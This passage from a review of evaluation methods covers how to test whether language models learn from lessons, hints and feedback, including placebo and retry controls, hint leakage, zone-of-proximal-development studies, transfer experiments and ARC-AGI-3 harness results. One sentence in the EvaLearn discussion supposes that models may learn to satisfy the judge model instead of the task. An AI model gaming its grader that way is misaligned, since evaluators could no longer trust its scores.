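A gain has several possible causes besides the content of the lesson, and each control arm removes one of them.

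| Arm | What the model receives before the retest problem | What the evaluator can rule out if the taught arm does better |
|---|---|---|
| Retry only | Nothing new, or "try again" | Another attempt was enough |
| Placebo hint | Text of matched length and tone with no useful content | A longer prompt or some encouragement was enough |
| Irrelevant lesson | A real lesson, in the same format, on an unrelated rule | Any orderly lesson would have helped, perhaps by prompting the model to write out its steps |
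| Answer only | The taught problem and its answer, with no explanation | Knowing that answer was enough |

The retry arm matters most for hint ladders, where the model tries again after each hint. Li and colleagues also found that the untaught student got a mathematics question right at least once in four tries 87.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a single try. The three extra tries therefore added 27 points without any hints, several times the effect of any lesson. Some of those successes were lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but lucky guesses raise scores on a hint ladder too.

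A retry arm can reverse a conclusion. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a small Qwen model competition mathematics problems along with four earlier solutions to each. On problems where all four were wrong, the model found the right answer 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when it saw only the problem. The earlier solutions made it worse, but without the retry arm, the 15.5% would look like learning from flawed attempts.

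Farmanfarmaian then replaced the wrong solutions with a placebo, solutions to other problems matched for length. With the placebo, accuracy was 16 points lower than with the problem alone. The wrong but relevant solutions seemed to help by about 4.5 points compared with the placebo, although the 95% interval ran from −2 to 12. The same solutions can therefore look harmful compared with the problem alone and slightly helpful compared with the placebo, so an evaluator should report both comparisons.

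In the experiment's placebo arm, 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions. A placebo for a mathematics problem should therefore not contain numbers that the model could mistake for the answer. Extra text can also shorten the model's own reasoning. The model wrote an average of 1,737 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the four wrong solutions in its prompt, compared with 8,310 when it saw only the problem, although both arms had the same length limit.

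Meaningless text can raise a score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. If an evaluator had used a lesson of that length without a placebo, they could have credited the whole rise to the lesson. GPT-5.5 changed by less than one point on each of four benchmarks, so the effect varies by model.

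A stable average can also hide large changes on individual questions. Mistral Large 3 lost only 3 points overall on GPQA, but its success rate fell by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Zhang and colleagues also asked each question 20 times without the extra text and compared random subsets of the answers. Differences between these subsets could only come from chance, so they subtracted the average size of those differences from the changes they had observed. An evaluator needs a similar correction to identify which problems a lesson helped with. The models in these tests used little or no reasoning before answering, and Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it.

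*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) shows how much a placebo can change an estimate. Relevant legal passages in Bangla seemed to help Llama-3.2-3B by 8.1 points compared with no extra text, but the benefit was only 2.9 points when the researchers used irrelevant passages of the same length as a placebo. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the estimate hardly changed, going from 4.5 to 4.0 points. Placebos are also easy to mismatch, and the researchers had to rebuild their first set of irrelevant passages because it was only about a quarter of the intended length.

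Random text is a crude placebo for a lesson because it lacks normal grammar and vocabulary as well as useful content. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) used it as a placebo when measuring how worked examples change a model's internal activity. Length alone accounted for 79% of the change in Llama 3.3 70B but only 14% in Granite 3.1 8B, so each model needs its own placebo run. Ovcharov acknowledges the problem with random text and suggests shuffling the real examples or giving them wrong answers instead.

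*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports controls of this kind for a model that reads images as well as text. Length and format alone could not explain the model's gains from examples. Shuffling the answers among the examples lowered accuracy, more so for larger models. But shuffled answers teach something false, so comparing against them probably overstates how much the correct examples helped.

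The answer-only arm tests whether the explanation helped. Farmanfarmaian ran a version of it by showing the model earlier answers without the working. On sets where at least two of the four earlier answers were correct, the full solutions beat the bare answers by 16 points when he scored the first answer in each response, but by less than one point when he scored the last. This large effect of the scoring rule is a good reason to fix the rule in advance.

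### Hints that give the answer away

*HINTEVAL* (Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) presents a free software toolkit that measures answer leakage in two ways. The lexical score counts words that the hint shares with the answer. The contextual score compares their meanings, so it can catch a hint that gives the answer in other words. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more leakage.

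Mozafari and colleagues had a language model write 2,500 hints for 500 trivia questions and discarded those that scored above 0.8, which left 2,214. Human raters gave the remaining hints an average of 1.76 for leakage on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatic scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.53, so the filter is useful but will miss some leaks and throw out some good hints.

The leakage score measures how much a hint resembles the answer, but an evaluator needs to know how much of the problem it solves for the model. One of their examples asks which musician's album *Bad* produced five number-one singles. The hint that he is known as the "King of Pop" scores 0.37 and the hint that he holds 39 Guinness World Records scores 0.53, although anyone who follows pop music will find the first far more revealing. In the shop problem, the hint "take 25 away from 100" shares no word with the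 answer "75", so the lexical score would pass it, even though it leaves the model only a subtraction to do.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) reports this kind of leak in an audit of hints for 1,200 problems. No hint copied the answer directly, but 1.42% of the longest hints and 0.08% of the shortest were equivalent to it. When the smaller model Qwen3-8B wrote the hints, the rates were 4.17% and 0.17%. A search for the answer's exact words would have found none of these.

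*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (Jangra and Muresan, 2025) checks hints for leaked answers with both an exact-match search and a language model that looks for subtler leaks. An evaluator could also test this more directly by giving a model the hint without the problem. A hint such as "take 25 away from 100" leaks if the model can work out the answer from it alone.

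Filtering hints can't remove the conflict between helping and leaking the answer. Jangra and Muresan had 18 models write hints for science questions, and found that the more a set of hints improved another model's answers, the more it tended to leak. Mozafari and colleagues found the same tendency in trivia hints. Jangra and Muresan also found more leakage in hints that responded to a learner's wrong answers than in hints written beforehand. A fixed ladder of hints that people have checked is therefore safer for comparing models than a teacher that improvises. Retesting on isomorphs also helps, because the answer to the taught problem is wrong on them.

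A model that writes lessons also makes mistakes. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models wrote hints to help correct wrong answers. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, and many of them repeated themselves, made unrelated claims or continued the problem text. The pattern also held in a sample of 100 problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that it didn't arise only because harder problems led to both longer hints and smaller gains.

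If a lesson is wrong, a model may score poorly on the retest only because it followed the lesson. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the example problems and solutions before teachers used them, but it had also written or collected those examples, and a model may miss the same error twice. A person, or at least a different model, should check the lesson before the learner sees it.

### Measuring a model's zone of proximal development

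The most direct application of Vygotsky's idea to language models comes from Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*. They sort questions by whether a model succeeds without help and whether it succeeds after seeing demonstrations, which are other questions with their answers. Let s₀ be the model's score on a question without demonstrations, s₁ its score with them, and τ the score that counts as a success. The zones are then:

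- solved alone: s₀ > τ
- zone of proximal development: s₀ < τ and s₁ > τ
- beyond reach: s₀ < τ and s₁ < τ

The experiments tested eight Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on GSM8K and on EZStance, where the task is to decide whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something.

Whether a question falls in the second or third zone depends on which demonstrations the model sees. Cui and Sachan wanted the best available ones, so they gathered candidates for each question. Some resembled the question together with its answer, some resembled the answer alone, and some were deliberately dissimilar. A greedy procedure then chose among them, which means that it took the best option at each step without planning ahead. It added the demonstration that most increased the probability the model gave to the true answer, then the next best, until there were eight:

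next demonstration = the c that maximizes P(true answer | demonstrations chosen so far, c, question)

With this help, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model came close to the two 70-billion-parameter models on GSM8K. KATE, an ordinary method that picks demonstrations similar to the question and doesn't use the answer, did about 20% worse on average.

Cui and Sachan describe their zone as a lower bound because better demonstrations might exist. That is true if the zone means every question that some set of demonstrations would help with. But the zone probably overstates what a model can learn, because a procedure that knows the answer can find demonstrations that push the model towards it without teaching anything. On EZStance, which has only three possible answers, eight demonstrations that all have the answer "against" might be enough to make the model answer "against".

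Searching through many candidate demonstrations adds to the problem. Suppose a useless demonstration has a 5% chance of changing a wrong answer to a right one. With 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An evaluator could estimate this inflation by running the same search with a wrong answer as the target. If the search leads the model to wrong answers nearly as often as to right ones, it measures how easily demonstrations sway the model. It is better to choose the demonstrations without using the answer and test them on isomorphs.

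To predict which zone a new question will fall into, Cui and Sachan extend item response theory:

P(correct) = σ(θ·α − d + g × θᶜ·αᶜ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in the Rasch model. θ is a list of numbers describing the model's skills, α describes how much the question depends on each skill, and d is the question's difficulty. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The last term, θᶜ·αᶜ, is learnability, or how much this model gains from demonstrations on this question. The switch g is 1 when there are demonstrations and 0 otherwise.

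Learnability can differ from question to question, unlike Embretson's modifiability. A small neural network estimates α, αᶜ and d from each question's text, so the equation also works for questions that no model has tried.

The equation can be tested by how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. On answers given with demonstrations, the equation scored 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.66 on EZStance, compared with 0.77 and 0.63 for the best version without the learnability term. The comparison somewhat favours the new equation, because Cui and Sachan fitted the other versions only to answers given without demonstrations. The learnability estimates also depend on demonstrations chosen using the true answer, so any inflation from that choice affects them too.

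Difficulty was a poor predictor of learnability. On GSM8K, demonstrations tended to help slightly more on questions that models were more likely to solve alone, while on EZStance they helped more on the harder questions. An evaluator therefore can't find teachable problems just by picking those of medium difficulty.

Different models also had different zones. Cui and Sachan measured the overlap between two models' zones as the number of questions in both, divided by the size of the smaller zone. For questions solved alone, the overlap averaged 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.70 on EZStance. For the zone of proximal development, it averaged 0.58 on both datasets and was 0.21 for one pair of models on GSM8K. Zone size may explain some of this difference, because two large zones overlap a lot by chance. Still, the zones differed even though all eight models belong to the same family, so a set of problems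 that suits one model's zone may not suit another's, especially if the other model comes from a different developer.

Demonstrations also made models fail some questions they had solved alone. With KATE, these losses reached 14 points of accuracy on GSM8K and 18 on EZStance, and for Llama-3-70B they outweighed the gains. Cui and Sachan were interested in ideal help, so they counted these questions as solved alone rather than giving them their own zone. An evaluator who wants to know what a lesson actually does should report them separately, since a net gain of 5 points could mean 5 gained and none lost, or 20 gained and 15 lost.

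### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how the scoring works. Models A and B each score 60% on a published test of 200 questions. The evaluator writes new isomorphs, again 200 for each stage, and gets these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Published test | 60% | 60% |
| New isomorphs, no help | 58% | 35% |
| New isomorphs, after a placebo | 60% | 49% |
| New isomorphs, after the lesson | 78% | 52% |
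| Gain score | 20 points | 17 points |
| Net teaching effect | 18 points | 3 points |

The net teaching effect is the score after the lesson minus the score after the placebo. The gain scores make the two models look almost equally teachable, but B also gains 14 of its 17 points after the placebo, which contains nothing useful. The placebo may have led B to write out more steps, or to put its answers in the form that the scoring program expects. The evaluator would have to read the answers to find out.

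To see how far chance could account for these effects, the evaluator counts the problems on which the two arms disagree. Let b be the number that a model solves only after the lesson, c the number it solves only after the placebo, and n the total. With one answer per problem in each arm, the standard error of the net effect is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose A solves 44 problems only after the lesson and 8 only after the placebo. The difference is 36 out of 200, or 18 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, runs from 11 to 25 points. If B's counts are 26 and 20, its interval runs from −4 to 10, so B's lesson may have had no effect. A's net effect is 15 points larger than B's, with an interval of roughly 6 to 24. If the evaluator collects several answers per problem, they should average those first,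 because answers to the same problem are not independent.

Even before any teaching, the evaluator has more reason to doubt B's published score than A's. B scores 25 points lower on the new isomorphs than on the published test, far more than chance would explain, while A's 2-point drop is well within chance. The isomorphs can't simply be harder for both models, since A's score barely changes. Memorization would explain B's drop, but so would a shortcut that works only on the published wording.

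The lesson adds separate information. The lesson's content helped A on new problems and may or may not have helped B. A had less room to improve than B, so room to improve doesn't explain A's larger effect. The evaluator still needs the transfer problems and the changed rule to check whether A learned only a shortcut.

Like one of Budoff's nongainers, B may only have needed a different explanation, and the evaluator can restart B and try one. But if the evaluator tries ten lessons and keeps the best, some of that lesson's apparent success will be luck, so B has to show the improvement again on isomorphs that weren't used to choose the lesson.

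## Do models carry what they are taught over to new problems?

Researchers have taught real models much as the evaluator taught models A and B, then tested them on different problems. How much the teaching helped depended largely on what it had in common with those problems.

### Shared skill or shared format

Guo, Didolkar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Beyond Pattern Matching*, made one of the first attempts to test whether models carry what they are taught over to new problems. They compared whether solved examples help a model more when they require the same mathematical skill as the test question or when they only share its format. Each arithmetic question required addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and came in one of four formats. For example, the same subtraction could appear as a question ("What is 190 - 8?"), an instruction ("Subtract 8 from 190"), a symbolic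 expression, or a word problem about someone's profit.

The models saw eight solved examples before each test question. In one condition, all eight shared the question's skill; in another, they shared its format; and in the baseline, they were a random mix. Compared with the baseline, Code Llama, a programming model, gained 0.8 percentage points from shared skills and lost 7.1 from shared formats. Llemma, a mathematics model, gained 2.2 points from shared skills and lost 2.6 from shared formats. Mistral, a general model, gained about 2 points in both conditions, with a slightly smaller gain from shared skills.

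Guo and colleagues took the first two results as a sign of understanding, since a model that only matched formats should not have done better with same-skill examples. But the gains were tiny, and most of the difference came from same-format examples hurting performance. Mistral didn't show the pattern at all. The models also had little left to learn, at least in the easier skills. In a related test, Llemma already got 98% of additions and 94% of subtractions right, so the examples could at most remind it which operation to use.

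Their second test is more convincing. They kept the format fixed and checked whether examples of each skill, such as addition, helped with that skill more than with others. For most skills, the examples did, and a shared format can't explain that.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions of a single skill or format. Fine-tuning may change a model too little to affect many answers, so they measured changes in the probability of its responses. They collected responses from a comparison model, which they had trained on random answers, and scored each one like this:

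score = [p₁(response) / p₀(response) − 1] × s

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the comparison model and the fine-tuned model, respectively, give that response, and s is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a right response from 0.20 to 0.25, the response scores 0.25. If it lowers the probability of a wrong response from 0.50 to 0.40, the response scores 0.20, because making a mistake less likely is also an improvement. With enough responses, the average score is twice the change in the chance of a right answer, so an average of 0.25 means that chance rose by 12.5 percentage points. Scoring 200 responses per question this way gave about the same results as counting the right answers among 5,000.

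After fine-tuning, shared skills no longer had a consistent advantage. Code Llama scored 0.25 for shared skill and 0.21 for shared format, Llemma scored 0.29 and 0.33, and Mistral, which got worse either way, scored −0.75 and −0.12. Training on one skill also improved the other skills about as much as the trained one. Guo and colleagues concluded that the models had picked up something common to all the questions, such as their format. They therefore saw understanding in prompting but not in fine-tuning.

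The training material may be partly to blame. The arithmetic answers were bare numbers, such as "96", with no working shown. A pupil who studied only an answer sheet might also learn little more than how to write the answers down.

### The method carries over more than the topic

Fine-tuning on worked solutions gave a very different result. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., October 2026) compared training on problems that shared a method with the test problems to training on problems that shared only their topic.

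The 2,000 problems came from two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). Half the problems in each topic needed invariant reasoning, which looks for something that stays the same through every change. The other half needed double counting, which counts the same collection in two ways and equates the results. This made four groups of 500 problems.

Suppose the test problems are about probability and need invariant reasoning. Goudarzi and colleagues trained one copy of a model on combinatorics problems that need invariant reasoning (same approach, different topic). They trained another on probability problems that need double counting (same topic, different approach). The quantity they wanted to estimate, called the estimand, is the average over test groups and training runs of:

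advantage = accuracy after same-approach training − accuracy after same-topic training

Each of the four groups took a turn as the test group, and they repeated the training three times, so each model's average covers 12 differences. The rotation guards against one group simply having better training problems. To see why, write the accuracy after training on a source group and testing on a target group as:

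accuracy = μ + u(source) + v(target) + w(source, target)

The target's difficulty, v, cancels in every difference because both copies take the same test. The quality of a source, u, cancels in the average because each group serves once as the same-approach source and once as the same-topic source. Only w remains, the effect of how a particular source and target fit together.

Same-approach training led to higher accuracy than same-topic training for all five models, by 8.2 to 16.2 points and by 10.8 on average. It also did better in each of the 20 combinations of model and test group. In a second experiment, which used number theory and geometry with two other approaches, it did better in all 20 combinations again, by 14.3 points on average. In the first experiment, same-topic training lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by an average of 6.3 points.

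The wording of the problems doesn't explain this. On two measures of similarity, the test problems were closer to the same-topic training problems, so a model relying on resemblance between questions should have done better after same-topic training.

The models could still have picked up a shortcut from the solutions and applied it to new problems. In the second experiment, the advantage averaged about 25 points on problems that need the pigeonhole principle and 4 points on those that need complement reasoning, which means counting the cases that don't qualify and subtracting them from the total. The pigeonhole principle implies, for example, that among 13 people at least two share a birth month. If a problem asks how many people guarantee a match, the answer is one more than the number of months. A model could learn to add one in number theory and do the same in geometry without following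 the argument, and Goudarzi and colleagues scored only final answers. An evaluator could check for this by asking how many people guarantee that three share a month, since the answer is 25 rather than 13.

The uneven result could have a more benign explanation. If the pigeonhole problems were better training material, they would raise the advantage on pigeonhole tests and lower it on complement tests, leaving the average unchanged.

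The experiment is better at separating the effects of method and topic than at distinguishing learning from recall. The problems were new, so memorized answers can't explain much of the result. But the models' original training surely included these methods, so the worked solutions may have taught them when to use a method they had already learned.

### Choosing near and far transfer problems

Goudarzi and colleagues' results suggest that a problem on the lesson's topic could be far transfer and a problem on a different topic near transfer, the reverse of how an evaluator might naturally label them.

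Suppose the lesson is that the shop calculates each change on the current price. The problem about the town of 2,000 people has a new topic but needs the same method. A question about what a coat cost before a 20% cut brought it down to $60 is closer to the lesson in topic, but the pupil has to work backward and divide 60 by 0.8 to get $75. If the evaluator labelled the town problem "far" and the coat problem "near", a model might do better on far transfer than on near transfer, which would seem nonsensical.

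It is better to sort transfer problems by the steps they need and to vary the topic separately. Campione and Brown's team had already defined transfer by whether a problem needed the taught rules or a new one. The coat question can also serve as a control. If a lesson on successive changes improves performance on the coat question as much as on the town problem, the lesson probably helped in a general way, such as by prompting more careful work.

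The advice is less certain for lessons given in a prompt. Goudarzi and colleagues taught small models (roughly 4 to 8 billion weights) by fine-tuning, and Guo and colleagues' prompting results support the advice only weakly.

Transfer can also mean combining two lessons. In exploratory experiments for *Dancing with Deer*, Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) found that both people and language models could work out how to use a novel English expression after seeing it once, but only the people could reason about two such expressions together. Retesting each expression separately would not have shown this difference.

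### Learning over a sequence of problems

A model may also improve just by working through related problems and seeing its answers marked. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 648 problems for *EvaLearn*, of six types including mathematics, logic and summarizing, and arranged them in 182 sequences of seven. One sequence has seven sliding-tile puzzles that differ in grid size, symbols and starting position. A judge model marked each answer, and the earlier problems, answers and feedback stayed in the prompt for the next problem.

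*EvaLearn* has five measures of learning:

- the overall accuracy across a sequence
- the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy at positions one to seven
- the average position of the first correct answer
- the longest run of correct answers
- the accuracy after leaving out the first few problems

Only the slope measures change directly, and it indicates learning only if the later problems are no harder than the earlier ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest slope, 2.08 points per problem, or about 12 points from the first problem to the seventh.

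The other measures depend heavily on what a model could do from the start. OpenAI's o3-mini, whose overall accuracy was 64.8%, got its first correct answer at position 1.57 on average. But a model with a constant 64.8% chance of solving each problem would get its first correct answer at about position 1.54 (1/0.648) without learning anything.

A clearer test is to compare a model's accuracy in the sequences with its accuracy when it gets each problem separately:

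| Model | Separately | In sequence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 64.8% | +10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4% | 35.6% | +7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 31.2% | 37.4% | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8% | 25.5% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 32.7% | +0.1 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3% | 31.2% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5% | 41.5% | −2.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1% | 51.6% | −5.5 |
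| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 46.4% | −9.3 |

Models that scored higher on separate problems did not reliably learn better. Of the three models that scored above 50% on separate problems, one had the largest gain and the other two had the largest losses. Across all nine models, the correlation between the score on separate problems and the change in score was about −0.4, which can't be distinguished from no relationship with so few models.

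The losses are examples of negative transfer, in which earlier material makes later performance worse. Cui and Sachan's demonstrations sometimes had the same effect. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on logic problems fell from 41.7% to 29.6%, and seven of the nine models got worse at summarizing. GPT-4o's overall score hardly changed, but it gained 18 points in mathematics and lost a little in logic and summarizing.

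The problems were newly written, and each model's separate score serves as a pretest, so the gains probably didn't come from stored answers. But the feedback also showed the models what the judge rewarded, and they may have learned to satisfy the judge. There was also no placebo sequence of unrelated problems, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1 learned badly from experience or just coped badly with a long prompt.

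### Invented rules and unfamiliar languages

If the lesson covers familiar material, a gain may only mean that the lesson prompted the model to use what it had already learned. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5 models descriptions of the rules and strategy of games such as tic-tac-toe and poker before they played. With the descriptions, the smallest model did worse at every game and the two largest did better at most of them. But each win rate comes from only 20 matches, so chance alone could easily move it by 10 percentage points.

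On six logic and planning tasks, hints of this kind raised accuracy by at most 6 points. The smallest model tested gained the most, about 3 points on average, and the largest gained about 1. The largest model had written the hints, so it can't have had much to learn from them.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from an overlapping team, addresses recall by teaching models things they could not already know. Experts spent about 20 hours on each of 500 documents and its tasks. They invented material such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real facts and definitions, or used obscure and very recent sources. A model has to read the document and then do a task such as deciding a court case under the invented law. Without the documents, the one model checked solved less than 1% of the tasks, so recall can explain very little of the gain from reading them.

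With the documents, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models probably do better. The marking was also strict, because tasks have 16.6 requirements on average and an answer that misses one fails. If its misses were independent, a model that met each requirement 92% of the time would pass about 25% of the tasks (0.92 to the power 16.6). About a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers had formatting errors, which aren't failures to learn the new law.

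Models learned rules more easily by reading them than by discovering them. They solved about 12% of the tasks in which they had to find a law in experimental data or work inside a simulated environment, roughly 6 percentage points below their success rate on the other tasks. An evaluator who teaches only by explanation may therefore overestimate how well a model learns from examples.

The models often ignored the document altogether. *Context-CoT* (2026), which describes a way to train models on such tasks, attributes similar failures to models relying on prior knowledge when the material is long and unfamiliar. It proposes having models first extract the relevant rules, then apply them.

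A model can also carry a lesson too far. After learning the odd pricing rule of one shop, it should still use the ordinary method for a savings account. *When Context Misleads* (2026) presents a benchmark for this, in which the examples in the prompt follow a special rule but the question asks for the answer in reality. The main score is:

reality rate = real-world answers / (real-world answers + special-rule answers)

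Answers that match neither rule don't count, which separates overuse of the lesson from ordinary mistakes. A test-teach-retest evaluation could include a few questions where the new rule doesn't apply, because a model that applies it everywhere would otherwise get full marks for transfer.

Rare languages are another source of unfamiliar material. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes LingGym, a 2025 benchmark in which models choose the missing word in sentences from 18 rare languages. The models did only slightly better than chance without information about the grammar, and all of them improved when they were given it. The scores without this information show how little the models could recall, so the design separates learning from recall fairly well.

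Many constructed languages borrow their words from natural languages, so a model that knows Spanish can guess many words of Esperanto. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, tested translation to and from 21 existing constructed languages and found that models did better when the vocabulary came from natural languages. A translation score in such a language therefore mixes learning with recall. An evaluator who wants to measure only learning should invent the vocabulary, as Guthke did for his language-aptitude test.

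### Games without instructions

The puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) come without a lesson. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation designed the first level of each game as an easy tutorial and the later levels to combine what the player has already worked out, so each game includes a test of transfer.

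Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on first sight. It scores a model on each level by comparing numbers of actions:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as that scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. A cap limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than the baseline, and later levels count for more.

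The foundation keeps the games used for official scores private and made them different from the published ones, because it believes models had trained on many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, had used the earlier puzzles' colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention them. Recalling a stored solution to a new private game is close to impossible, but a developer could still give a model useful habits by training it on thousands of similar games.

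When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. By July the best official result was 7.78%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives those from December:

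| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports. The earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's September count. ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics, so that figure may have changed.

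A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's scores. Under the standard harness, the model lost most of its reasoning after every move, so its low score partly measured forgetting.

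*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the software too much credit in its title. The adapter preserves reasoning that the model has already done and contains no solutions to the games. Some other harnesses do contain help from their designers. Researchers built one such harness around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on a further one. That failure shows that the designers' strategy transferred poorly, and is weak evidence of what the model can learn.

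These results are the best evidence here that current models can work out unfamiliar rules and use them on harder problems. They also show that a retest score depends on how much of the lesson is still in the model's context, so evaluators should report what the harness keeps there. But because the games offer no help, evaluators can't use the scores to predict how much a hint would help a stuck model.

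## Do more hints and better feedback lead models to the right answer?

The number of hints a learner needs is a meaningful score only if each further hint brings the learner closer to the answer, or at least does no harm. Examiners testing children have little chance to check this, because they stop giving hints once the child succeeds. With a model, the evaluator can go back and give the next hint anyway.

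### The smallest hint that works

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, ran a check of this kind on problems from three mathematics competitions. They used two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B, a "thinking" version that reasons at length before it answers and an "instruct" version that answers more directly. They cut the thinking version's reasoning into episodes at phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", and gave the instruct version the problem together with the first k episodes. They define the minimum effective hint as:

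K\* = the smallest k for which the instruct model, given the problem and episodes 1 to k, answers correctly

A K\* of 0 means the model needs no hint. If the model fails at every length, K\* is set to N, the total number of episodes, so a problem the model never solves gets the same value as one it solves only with the whole trace. When partial traces worked, the instruct model needed 27.5% of the episodes on average.

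Only 25 to 32% of problems stayed solved as the hint included more of the trace. On the rest, the model solved the problem with a shorter hint but failed it with a longer one.

Fan and colleagues attribute this pattern to later episodes distracting the model. Chance could produce much the same thing, because their search algorithm takes only one answer at each length. Suppose the hints work from some point on, and the model then succeeds 90% of the time. It would get through ten more lengths without a failure only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The result shows that one success is poor evidence that the model will succeed again with more help, but it doesn't prove that extra hints do harm.

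Luck also makes K\* too small, because each added episode gives the model another try, as each extra demonstration did in Cui and Sachan's search. Fan and colleagues report that 90% of the problems that needed hints were solved within the first 25 episodes, which they take as a sign that the crucial steps come early. They may be right, but showing it would require a retry arm. An early episode may also already contain the answer, since the thinking version often reaches an answer before it starts checking its work.

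These problems matter a great deal for anyone who wants to use K\* to compare learners, but less for the original goal of training the thinking version to write less.

### A better way to count hints

Suppose two models have these invented success rates on a problem with a five-hint ladder, where the fifth hint gives the answer away:

| Hints given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
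| Model C | 10% | 15% | 20% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Model D | 30% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 35% | 95% |

The third hint clearly helps C, while D is helped only by being told the answer. But if the examiner stops at the first success, D has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) of finishing with one hint or none, compared with 24% for C. D will usually get the better score because it makes more lucky guesses.

Repeated sampling fixes most of this. The evaluator tests the model perhaps 20 times at every level of the ladder, in a new conversation each time. The score is the first level from which the success rate stays above one half, which is 3 for C and 5 for D. With 20 answers, each rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so a drop between neighbouring levels must be about 30 points to be clearly more than chance.

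Fitting a curve uses all the answers at once:

P(success with k hints) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a × (k − k₀))

Here c is roughly the success rate without help, a is how steeply the curve rises, and σ turns any number into a probability, as before. The score is k₀, the number of hints at which the model solves half of what it would otherwise have failed. It is a little under 3 for C and about 4.5 for D. If the evaluator leaves out the fifth hint because it leaks the answer, D's curve is flat and has no meaningful k₀, which is the right result. Because the curve can only rise, it would hide a drop in success caused by a confusing hint, so the evaluator should also publish the success rate at each number of hints.

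### Good hints and bad ones

Hints can raise a model's score when extra attempts don't. In *HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model solved 6 of 29 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With step-by-step hints from GPT-5.2, it solved 20. Taking the most common answer from eight unaided attempts left the score at 6. This is a weaker control than a retry arm, which would count a problem as solved if any of the eight attempts was right. GPT-5.2 was also given the solution when it wrote the hints, and it wrote about 12 per problem, each covering the next step, so together they may amount to most of a solution.

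Poor hints can be worse than none. On 74 problems from another benchmark, MATH-500, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76% without hints but only 54% with hints from a small model that hadn't been trained to write them. After Hossain and colleagues trained the small model on hints for 101 problems, its hints raised the score to 80%. If an evaluator used the untrained small model, a low score would partly reflect the poor hints.

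### Ten rounds of feedback

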